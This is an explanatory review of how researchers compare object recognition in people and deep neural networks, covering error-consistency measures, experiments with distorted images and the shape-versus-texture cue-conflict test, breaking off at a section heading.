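# How neural networks and human vision differ in their errors and in how they learn

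## How human and machine vision are compared

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science study whether deep neural networks name the objects in pictures the way people do. These networks are computer programs that learn the task from examples. Cognitive scientists would like to use them as working models of human sight, and engineers hope that a network whose mistakes resemble people's will work better on unfamiliar images and deserve more trust.

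The field took its present shape after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest. It learned from 1.2 million photographs and then sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, put the later record at under 1%. Once networks could name ordinary photographs about as well as people, accuracy no longer distinguished the two, so researchers began comparing their errors.

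### Networks, objectives and the visual brain

A deep network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last gives one number per category, which a final step turns into probabilities.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. During training, the program labels a batch of photographs, computes how far its answers are from the correct ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. AlexNet, which is small by current standards, has about 60 million weights.

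Researchers call the quantity that training improves the *objective*. In the procedure above, the objective is correct labelling. In self-supervised training, the program computes the objective from the images, without human labels. For example, it might crop one photograph in two ways and adjust the weights until both crops produce similar activity in the network, while different photographs produce different activity. Neither objective includes similarity to human vision, so a network can become very accurate by means that have little to do with how people see.

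Three families of model are often compared with human vision. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image at each layer, so a filter for vertical edges can detect one anywhere in the image. AlexNet and the later VGG and ResNet models are convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. A vision-language model learns from images together with text. The best-known example, CLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions, and it names an object by finding which of several phrases ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a chair") fits the picture best. The families overlap somewhat, because "vision-language" describes the training data and the other two names describe the architecture. CLIP, for example, has both convolutional and transformer versions.

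In humans, the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas, supports object recognition. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, where neurons respond to features such as edges at particular places in view. The signals then pass through intermediate areas to the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects across changes in size and position. The layers of a neural network loosely resemble this chain, and neuroscience inspired the first networks, but Wichmann and Geirhos warn against taking the word "neural" literally. Real neurons have dynamics and connections that the units of a network lack.

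### The standard experiment

Most of the comparisons concern *core object recognition*, the quick and seemingly effortless naming of an object as a cat, a car or a house. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) describe the usual set-up in *Beyond accuracy*. A picture appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds, about the length of a single glance, and the person then picks one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In this group's experiments, a burst of high-contrast visual noise immediately follows the picture, and people have to answer quickly. Both measures limit how much people can use slower feedback within the brain and deliberate reasoning, which have no equivalent in most of the networks.

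A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, many as specific as a single breed of dog. Researchers assign these labels to the 16 broad categories using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They average the network's probabilities over all the labels in each category and take the category with the highest average as its answer. If they added the probabilities instead, "dog" could win merely because ImageNet contains so many breeds.

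Researchers compare human and machine vision by showing people and networks the same images, which must be hard enough to cause errors. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people and networks both score around 96%, leaving only about four errors per hundred images to compare. Researchers therefore blur the pictures, add noise, reduce them to outlines, or alter them in other ways. The largest collection of this kind comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), for which Geirhos and colleagues gathered more than 85,000 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 networks on the same images.

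Such pictures are usually called *out-of-distribution* images. For a network, this means images unlike those it learned from. People have no fixed training set, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for humans by difficulty. The more a type of image lowers human accuracy below the level for undistorted pictures, the further out of distribution it is.

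### From accuracy to error consistency

Accuracy doesn't show which pictures an observer gets wrong. Two observers who each name 95 of 100 pictures correctly may have missed the same five pictures or five entirely different ones. Counting how often they are right or wrong together is not enough to show whether they make the same errors, because these observers would agree on 90 pictures even if they had no errors in common.

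What is missing is a correction for chance. Call the two accuracies p₁ and p₂, and suppose the observers' errors have nothing to do with each other. Both are then right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which gives

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed overlap is the share of images on which the two really were both right or both wrong. Geirhos and colleagues define *error consistency* as the excess of the observed over the expected overlap, divided by the largest excess there is room for:

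κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Researchers compare the errors of two observers, such as a person and a neural network, using Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists have long used to measure agreement between raters. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, 1 means errors on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that one observer tends to fail where the other succeeds.

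In an invented example, a person and a network both label 200 silhouettes. The person gets 75% right and the network 54%, which are the average accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues report for people and convolutional networks on silhouettes.

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 93 | 57 | 150 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

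By chance, the two would be expected to agree on a proportion of 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52 of the images. They agree on 93 + 35 = 128 images, or 64%, so κ = (0.64 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.25.

The highest κ this pair could have reached is about 0.56, so the 0.25 should be compared with that rather than with 1. The person succeeded on 42 more images than the network did, so they must disagree on at least 42 of the 200. Their overlap therefore can't exceed 158 out of 200, or 0.79, which limits κ to 0.27 / 0.48, or about 0.56. κ can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate. If just one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however many the other makes. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

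*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete interpretation of κ. In its model, the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. κ equals the copied share if the two observers are equally accurate, and otherwise equals that share times a factor that depends on the mismatch in accuracy. In the invented case the factor is about 0.78, so the network behaves as if it had copied about 32% of the person's results. If the person is instead treated as copying the network, the figure is 24%. The factor is 1 when the observer being copied is right exactly half the time.

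### What shared errors can prove

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can return identical lists by different steps. Errors can also match because some images are hard for everybody. If heavy blur has made a dog unrecognizable, two observers will both miss it whatever their methods.

κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may only have met a hard question, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option they probably share a misunderstanding. Their measure, *misclassification agreement*, takes only the images that both observers got wrong and computes how often the two gave the same wrong label, again with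 a correction for chance. In the invented case there are 35 such images. If the labels match on 14 of them (0.40), and the two observers' general preferences among labels would produce a match on 0.10 by luck, misclassification agreement is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33.

The two measures sometimes give different results. Across the altered images of the 2021 collection, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found pairs of observers with high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily corrupted images where both did badly. They also found pairs with low κ but high misclassification agreement, mostly where both did well and there were few images that both got wrong. Neither measure means much alone when accuracy is very high or very low.

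What counts as a good score also depends on how consistent people are. People don't agree perfectly with each other, and the same person may answer the same picture differently on another day, while most vision networks give the same output every time. *Decision-margin consistency*, which proposes an alternative measure, points out that ignoring this human variability leads to underestimating agreement. Even two people with identical strategies could show a modest κ. This weakens the claim that systems with the same strategy must make similar errors, at least for any single measured κ, because a low value between a person and a network may partly reflect noise in the person.

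For this reason, researchers judge networks against the *human-human ceiling*, the agreement between people on the same images. For example, on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and a standard ResNet. The hypothetical network's κ of 0.25 would be good on images where people reach 0.3 but poor where they reach 0.6.

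Xu, Dickens and colleagues score each network by dividing its agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same kind of image, which serves as the ceiling. They exclude distortions so severe that people only guess, because agreement between people is then too low for the ratio to be meaningful. They conclude that no model approaches the ceiling overall, although several networks come near the human level of misclassification agreement on mildly distorted images. They tested networks ranging from VGG to the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP, so their results do not show how systems from 2025 and 2026 would do.

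The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading because it refers to the average agreement between pairs of noisy human observers, which a network can in principle exceed. A program that always gave the most common human answer could well agree with each person more than any two people agree with each other.

### How precise the numbers are

For years most papers reported κ as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues added one by *bootstrapping*, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular images in the test. From a set of 160 images, for example, the computer draws 160 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others are left out, and recalculates κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form an interval around the original κ. Klein and colleagues applied this procedure to the entire calculation of the 2021 comparison,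 including its averages over observers, severity levels and types of distortion.

People still agreed with each other more than any of the 52 networks agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with that of at least one neighbour. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with each resampled one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found an average of 0.88. So the data are enough to distinguish a network near the top from one near the bottom, but many of the finer differences that papers have reported are within the noise.

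Klein and colleagues got a similar result for Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to primate brains and behaviour. A version of CLIP came first for error consistency, and any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals rest on more assumptions because the networks' individual answers were not available and had to be simulated with the copying model.

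Bootstrapping doesn't remove the problem of unequal accuracies. Pairs of people usually have better-matched accuracies than a person and a network, and that alone makes a higher κ between people more likely. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from how many errors networks make rather than which ones. Klein and colleagues advise experimenters to collect at least 1,000 answers per observer and to aim for accuracies around 75%. In their simulations, the interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 answers, roughly the size of the human-machine difference that the 2021 comparison was meant to measure.

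### Three meanings of convergence

When researchers write that networks are converging with human vision, they may mean that the two make the same errors, represent images internally in the same way, or learn along the same path. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. κ and misclassification agreement compare only errors.

To compare internal representations, researchers record brain activity while a person or a monkey looks at a set of images, and record the activity of a network's units on the same images. An *encoding score* measures how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. Researchers fit a linear function, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to the brain responses for some of the images, and test its predictions on the rest. The score leaves out units that have no counterpart in the brain, because the fit can give them a weight of zero.

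*Representational similarity analysis* compares a brain and a network without fitting the responses of one to those of the other. For each system, the researcher measures how much the responses to every pair of images differ, which gives a table of 4,950 distances for 100 images. If both systems respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a cat and a lorry, the two tables will correlate. The method doesn't show which features produce the distances, so a network that groups animals by their fur could match a brain that groups them by their outline.

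Errors are much easier to collect than brain recordings, so it would be useful to know whether shared errors are a sign of shared representations. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity are fairly strongly related, but they could compare internal representations only between machines. At least one comparison between brains and networks doesn't fit this pattern. CORnet-S was designed to resemble the ventral stream and led the Brain-Score ranking of its day, but Geirhos and colleagues found that its errors were no more like human errors than those of an ordinary ResNet. Scientists also disagree about how much it proves when a network predicts brain activity well.

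A *training trajectory* is the order in which a system acquires its abilities or representations, and how fast it acquires them. Two systems can reach the same accuracy, and even make the same errors, after learning things in a different order. They can also follow the same order but stop at different points along it. Trajectories are easy to study in a network, because researchers can save the weights at intervals and test each saved copy as if it were a separate observer. To study them in people, researchers have to test children of different ages. Order is easier to compare than speed, because comparing speed requires converting a number of training images into months of a child's life, and the conversion depends on what counts as a single image for a child who sees continuously while awake.

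## Errors on distorted photographs

A distortion such as blur removes some of the information in a photograph. If people and neural networks recognise objects from the same information, they should fail on the same blurred photographs. Experiments since 2020 have mostly found much less overlap in their errors than this predicts, though the amount depends on the network, the images it learned from and the severity of the distortion.

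### Silhouettes, line drawings and convolutional networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with ten people who had labelled the same pictures in an earlier experiment. The pictures included 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings that an edge detector had extracted from photographs, and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

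On the line drawings and the cue-conflict images, error consistency (κ) between networks and people was close to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet explained less than 1% of the variation in κ, and AlexNet, from 2012, agreed with people about as well as its far more accurate successors did. On silhouettes, however, κ rose with accuracy, which explained about a quarter of the variation. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks agreed less with people, but that comparison is based on two observers and very few errors.

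In all three experiments, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed among themselves. The highest κ, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and different patterns of connections. Variability in people's responses may partly explain why they agreed less among themselves than the networks did. But it can't explain why networks agreed so little with people, because pairs of people, in which both observers are noisy, still reached a κ of 0.33 on the cue-conflict images.

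CORnet-S, the network built to resemble the ventral stream, is recurrent, meaning its layers feed their output back into themselves for several steps, while the other sixteen networks pass signals forward only once. On the cue-conflict images, its κ with people was only 0.066, below even AlexNet's 0.080, and its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Even the person CORnet-S matched best agreed with it less than the two least similar people agreed with each other. The feedback therefore made almost no difference to which pictures the network got wrong, though Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that it matters more for harder images.

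### Larger training sets

All of these networks had learned from the same photographs, which might be why they made the same mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared a broader set of 52 networks, which differed in training objective, architecture and the size of their training sets, from about one million to about one billion images. They included 24 standard convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks, five vision transformers and CLIP. The researchers also had to collect new human data, because different people had seen different images in an earlier experiment with twelve of the distortions. Those answers could be used to measure how accurate people were, but not to check whether they missed the same pictures.

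The best networks caught up with people in accuracy. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images had a higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets of altered pictures. People saw each picture only briefly, though, and might have done better with more time.

More training data improved accuracy more than any change of design did. Networks with a standard design trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on only one million. Changing the training objective helped much less, and self-supervised networks were mostly no more robust than ordinary ones. Three versions of a method called SimCLR did better on noisy, low-contrast and edge-filtered pictures, but this was due to *augmentation*, the practice of training on randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of each image. Networks trained on human labels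 with the same augmentation did just as well.

Adversarial training uses images with small changes computed to mislead the network. The stronger this training was, the worse the network performed on images with ordinary distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

The pattern of the networks' errors changed less than their accuracy. Most networks still made the same mistakes as one another, even when one had learned from labels and another without them, and people still made different ones. Networks with training sets ten to a thousand times larger agreed with people more on many but not all of the picture sets. This suggests that the training images affect which pictures a network misclassifies more than the training objective does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks with the most data also differed from the standard ones in size and training procedure.

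### Distortions that are rare on the web

Training on huge collections of web images also makes the results harder to interpret. The web has many blurred, grainy and badly compressed photographs, so a network that handles blur well may do so only because it saw a lot of it in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) checked whether this problem affects ImageNet-C, for years the standard set of corrupted photographs. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out of distribution for a network trained on such a collection.

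They therefore devised six artificial distortions that web images are unlikely to contain, each at five levels of severity. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers. For each answer, they looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the standard experiment, and then chose one of 16 categories. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels, for people and for two of the 58 networks, EVA-G and ResNet-50. Guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer and had the highest overall score, while ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network.

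| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, roughly vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
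| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Mean | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines results from several people. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both are general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images.

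Li and colleagues describe the results as a turning point, after which the best networks match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The table supports a narrower claim, because EVA-G's lead over the best people comes entirely from the last three distortions. The best person did better on each of the first three, so people could have beaten EVA-G on a different set of six.

A network may be able to outperform people on the sticker images without seeing as they do. At the highest level of distortion, patches hide about 92% of the object, and some networks still name it more often than people can. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks use the remaining background, as someone might guess "boat" from a strip of sea, but they didn't test this directly. They did show that the images contain information that people don't use. After further training on photographs with these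 same distortions, a large vision transformer improved from 24.6% to 67.4% on the sticker images. People had no comparable practice, so it isn't clear how much of that information they could learn to use.

The κ between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the paper's plot caption, but the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues note that older networks had a similar range, and conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They may be right, but each picture was shown to only one person, so the study can't measure how consistent people's errors are with each other. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 0.45 is a good score.

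### A common scale of human difficulty

There is no obvious way to tell whether a certain amount of blur is more severe than a certain amount of noise. Many comparisons therefore average over all levels of distortion, which mixes nearly intact pictures with pictures that nobody can recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues instead placed 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single level, on their scale of human difficulty. The human answers came from the 2021 collection, with four people for each condition.

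The scale uses Glass's Δ, a statistic that expresses a change relative to the normal spread of scores. The first step converts each accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. Then

Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

Without distortion, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people to 80% accuracy (a logit of 1.39) would score −2.7, one that reduced them to 50% (a logit of 0) would score −7.6, and one that reduced them to guessing among 16 categories would score about −17. The formula leaves out the spread of scores on the distorted pictures because people vary more on some distortions, and dividing by that larger spread would make those distortions look milder than they are.

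On this scale, conditions that look nothing alike can be equally hard. A moderate blur, for example, scores about the same as a filter that keeps only edges and fine detail. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four regimes. The *reference* regime contains undistorted pictures and those with negligible damage. *Near-OOD* (out-of-distribution) conditions lower human accuracy moderately, *far-OOD* conditions lower it severely, and in *extreme-OOD* conditions people only guess.

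People performed at chance level in eleven conditions, including the strongest blur and a contrast of 1%. These eleven conditions made up the extreme regime, which Xu and colleagues left out of the comparison with networks. Including them in an average would lower every network's agreement with people for reasons unrelated to the network.

People also make different kinds of mistakes under mild and severe distortion. Under mild distortion, they tend to miss the same pictures and often choose the same wrong label, as if the damaged picture resembled a particular alternative. Under severe distortion, their answers vary more from person to person. The difficulty of a condition was a better predictor of which categories people confused than the type of distortion was. Mistakes on slightly blurred pictures may therefore resemble mistakes on slightly noisy pictures more than mistakes on very blurred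 ones.

### Different rankings for mild and severe distortions

For each of 31 networks, Xu and colleagues averaged κ and misclassification agreement and expressed the result as a share of the human-human ceiling. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models both matched people better than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, vision transformers rose to about the level of the vision-language models, and convolutional networks fell behind both. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all support the order given here.) Only the vision-language models ranked high at both levels of distortion, and they were still well below the ceiling.

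The vision transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks under mild distortion, but their errors were less like people's. Ranking the networks by accuracy alone would have put them in the wrong order as models of human vision.

Under heavy blur or noise, the agreement (κ) between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. This result is harder to interpret, because convolutional networks do badly on heavily blurred pictures, and κ is bound to be close to zero for any observer that is hardly ever right, whatever features it uses. The scale equalises difficulty for people but not for networks, so a picture that is hard for a person can be nearly impossible for one network and easy for another.

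There are other reasons not to attribute the rankings to architecture. The vision transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from far larger collections of captioned images, in one case about two billion. Their advantage could come from language, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or from the amount of data, which had the largest effect on accuracy in 2021. The web images probably also included many blurry pictures, and the vision-language models had an exceptionally high κ with people under severe blur.

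*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) offers some further evidence for vision-language models, using undistorted photographs of household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Only CoCa, a network trained on images and text, reproduced the order in which people found the categories easy or hard. CoCa's training differed from that of the other networks in more than the use of text, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of language either.

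### The direction of confusions

People judge a robin to be more like a bird than a bird is like a robin. Mistakes in naming pictures can be lopsided too, with one category mistaken for another more often than the reverse. Neither κ nor misclassification agreement measures this. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the direction of such mistakes in people and networks across twelve kinds of distortion in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*.

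Suppose an observer sees 100 distorted photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and calls 12 of the cats "dog" and 4 of the dogs "cat". The difference between the two error rates is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. With 16 categories, there are 120 pairs of categories to compare in this way. *Breadth* is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ, and *strength* is the average difference among those pairs.

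People's confusions were slightly lopsided across many pairs of categories (breadth 0.712, strength 0.042). Networks had fewer lopsided pairs, but the imbalance in each was much stronger (breadth 0.535, strength 0.141). When a network failed, it tended to give the same few answers, though its most common wrong answer changed more from one distortion to another than people's did.

Accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because three standard convolutional networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) were about as accurate as people on these pictures, but their confusions were much more lopsided overall.

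Training on distorted pictures reduced the networks' asymmetry but did not produce the human pattern. Networks trained on a single distortion, or on a mixture of several kinds of noise, had about the same overall asymmetry as people, so a single overall score would have made them look human-like. The strength of their asymmetry fell to 0.030 and 0.025 respectively, below the human level, but its breadth was only 0.503 and 0.583.

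A high κ didn't guarantee a human-like pattern either. Caglar and colleagues took the newer networks that rank highest for error consistency, including CLIP and a large vision transformer, and combined the answers from all severity levels of each distortion. These networks had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people.

Human breadth rose from 0.712 to 0.923 between the two analyses, which shows a weakness in the measure. A pair counts as lopsided if its two rates differ at all, so a single stray answer can be enough. Such chance differences become more likely as more answers are combined, and people answer more erratically than networks do. Breadth was also lower for individual people than for people combined, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of answers. The difference in strength between people and networks is more reliable. Each person's average strength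 was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the averages for standard networks and those trained from scratch on distorted images ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

It is less clear whether the human pattern of many weak asymmetries is an advantage. Caglar and colleagues calculated how much information an observer's answers preserve about the true category for a given amount of error. In simulations with accuracy held constant, answers with many weak asymmetries preserved more information than answers with a few strong ones. In the real data, differences in accuracy accounted for most of the relationship, so the evidence that the human pattern helps comes mainly from simulations.

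### From errors to features

Xu and colleagues infer what information a network uses by comparing how distortions affect networks and people. If blur reduces a network's accuracy more than people's, the network probably relies more on the fine detail that blur removes. If covering an object with stickers reduces the network's accuracy less than people's, the network must be using something that people ignore or can't use. This argument works best when one system succeeds where the other fails, because success proves that the picture still contained usable information.

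The argument is less useful for identifying which information a network needed. Blur removes surface texture, but also whiskers, thin legs and the sharp edges of small objects, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing any of these.

Agreement between networks and people is even harder to interpret. In a mildly distorted picture of a cat, the outline and the fur are both still recognizable as a cat's. A network that used only the fur and a person who used only the outline would succeed on many of the same pictures and might fail on many of the same ones. This could explain why convolutional networks match people fairly well under mild distortion but diverge from them as the distortion increases. Xu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people also use texture while it remains clear. The data fit both explanations.

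The choice of pictures can also create a difference between people and networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs, or lowered their resolution, until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, a tiny further reduction lowered human accuracy by 0.71 on average and machine accuracy by 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the machines lacked, but they had chosen the crops based on where people failed. When another group chose crops based on where a network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's did.

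Experiments on distorted photographs differ in how they define severity. Li and colleagues set their highest severity at the point where either people or one particular vision transformer could only guess, while Xu and colleagues defined severity by human accuracy alone. Both definitions are valid, but how weak a network appears under "severe" distortion depends partly on whether severity is based only on human performance or also on a network's.

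Testing many distortions helps show which features a network uses, because few combinations of features would let it match people on blur, noise, missing colour and hidden parts all at once. A more direct way to test whether an observer relies on shape or texture is to show a picture that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

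## Images whose shape and texture disagree

In the cue-conflict test, an observer names the object in a picture that has the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Answering "cat" counts as choosing by shape, and answering "elephant" counts as choosing by texture.

Researchers make these pictures by *style transfer*. A trained convolutional network represents a picture's content by which units respond at which positions, and its style by which units tend to respond together, regardless of position. A program adjusts a new image until its content matches a photograph of a cat and its style matches a close-up of elephant skin.

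In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images this way from 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, all drawn from 16 categories. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For objects such as bottles, it was a picture crowded with bottles. The four networks in the main experiment had labelled all the original pictures correctly, so they could recognise each cue on its own. Ten people saw the combined images, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

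*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

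The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose a network labels 1,280 such images, and 200 answers follow shape, 600 follow texture and 480 follow neither. Its shape bias is 200 / 800 = 25%, though only 16% of all its answers follow shape. If the network then gets worse at recognising textures, so that only 200 answers follow texture and 880 follow neither, its shape bias doubles to 50%, even though the number of answers that follow shape is still 200.

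### Stylised training and other influences

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the texture bias by training ResNet-50 on a new version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicated the category. They used style transfer to replace the texture of each photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

The same architecture could therefore learn to follow either cue. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ordinary photographs can use texture as a shortcut because it is enough to identify most of the objects. They supported this with BagNets, networks that examine only small patches and can't combine them into a larger shape. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the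 stylised pictures instead, the figure was only 10%. A ResNet-101 trained on another collection, Open Images, had a similar texture bias, so the shortcut isn't peculiar to ImageNet.

The network trained on stylised images was also more accurate under most of the distortions in the group's own tests, though not under blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, however, training on stylised images alone gave an error score of 77.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training (lower is better). Only training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images clearly improved the score, to 69.3.

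Other changes to training also affect shape bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that augmentation such as blurring increased it more than changes of architecture did. The paper also found that a network's intermediate layers can contain information about shape that its final answer doesn't use. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) compared, under the same conditions, several methods designed to reduce texture bias and found that some had no statistically significant effect.

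Making networks larger seemed to be another solution. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported that their network came closer than any earlier model to the human balance of shape and texture. The largest previous vision transformer of this kind had 4 billion parameters.

Later vision-language models didn't consistently continue this trend. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found no clear relationship between shape bias and the size of the language model. One version of InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, had a shape bias of 68%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest in the comparison. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer systems may score differently.

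### Problems with the test images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests with cue-conflict images favoured texture for networks and shape for people. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers much more of the picture than the object does. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

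Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on images with the texture around the object removed. Shape bias rose substantially, and for ordinary networks the increase was about as large as the one stylised training produces on the original images. There was already a hint of this in 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still mostly followed shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

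People may also have chosen the shape because they couldn't recognise the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in images from the test. Agreement on the labels, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

In one of their original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but their answers still favoured shape. The researchers concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. Another possible explanation is that many of the textures were too unclear to name.

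Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks use their full set of labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with the full set and 40% with the restricted one, even though the networks and images are the same.

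Kim and colleagues therefore built a test from 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture, with ten categories for each. They scored shape and texture separately by the *reciprocal rank* of the correct label, which is 1 if the network ranks that label first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 relied on the two cues about equally. Texture made up 0.49 of the combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

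The new test avoids ambiguous pictures, but none of its images contain competing cues, so it doesn't show what the network would do with a clock that had the surface of a strawberry. The shape categories (such as clocks) also differ from the texture categories (such as strawberries), so equal scores for shape and texture could mean that the chosen clocks were about as easy to recognize as the chosen strawberries.

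### Removing one cue at a time

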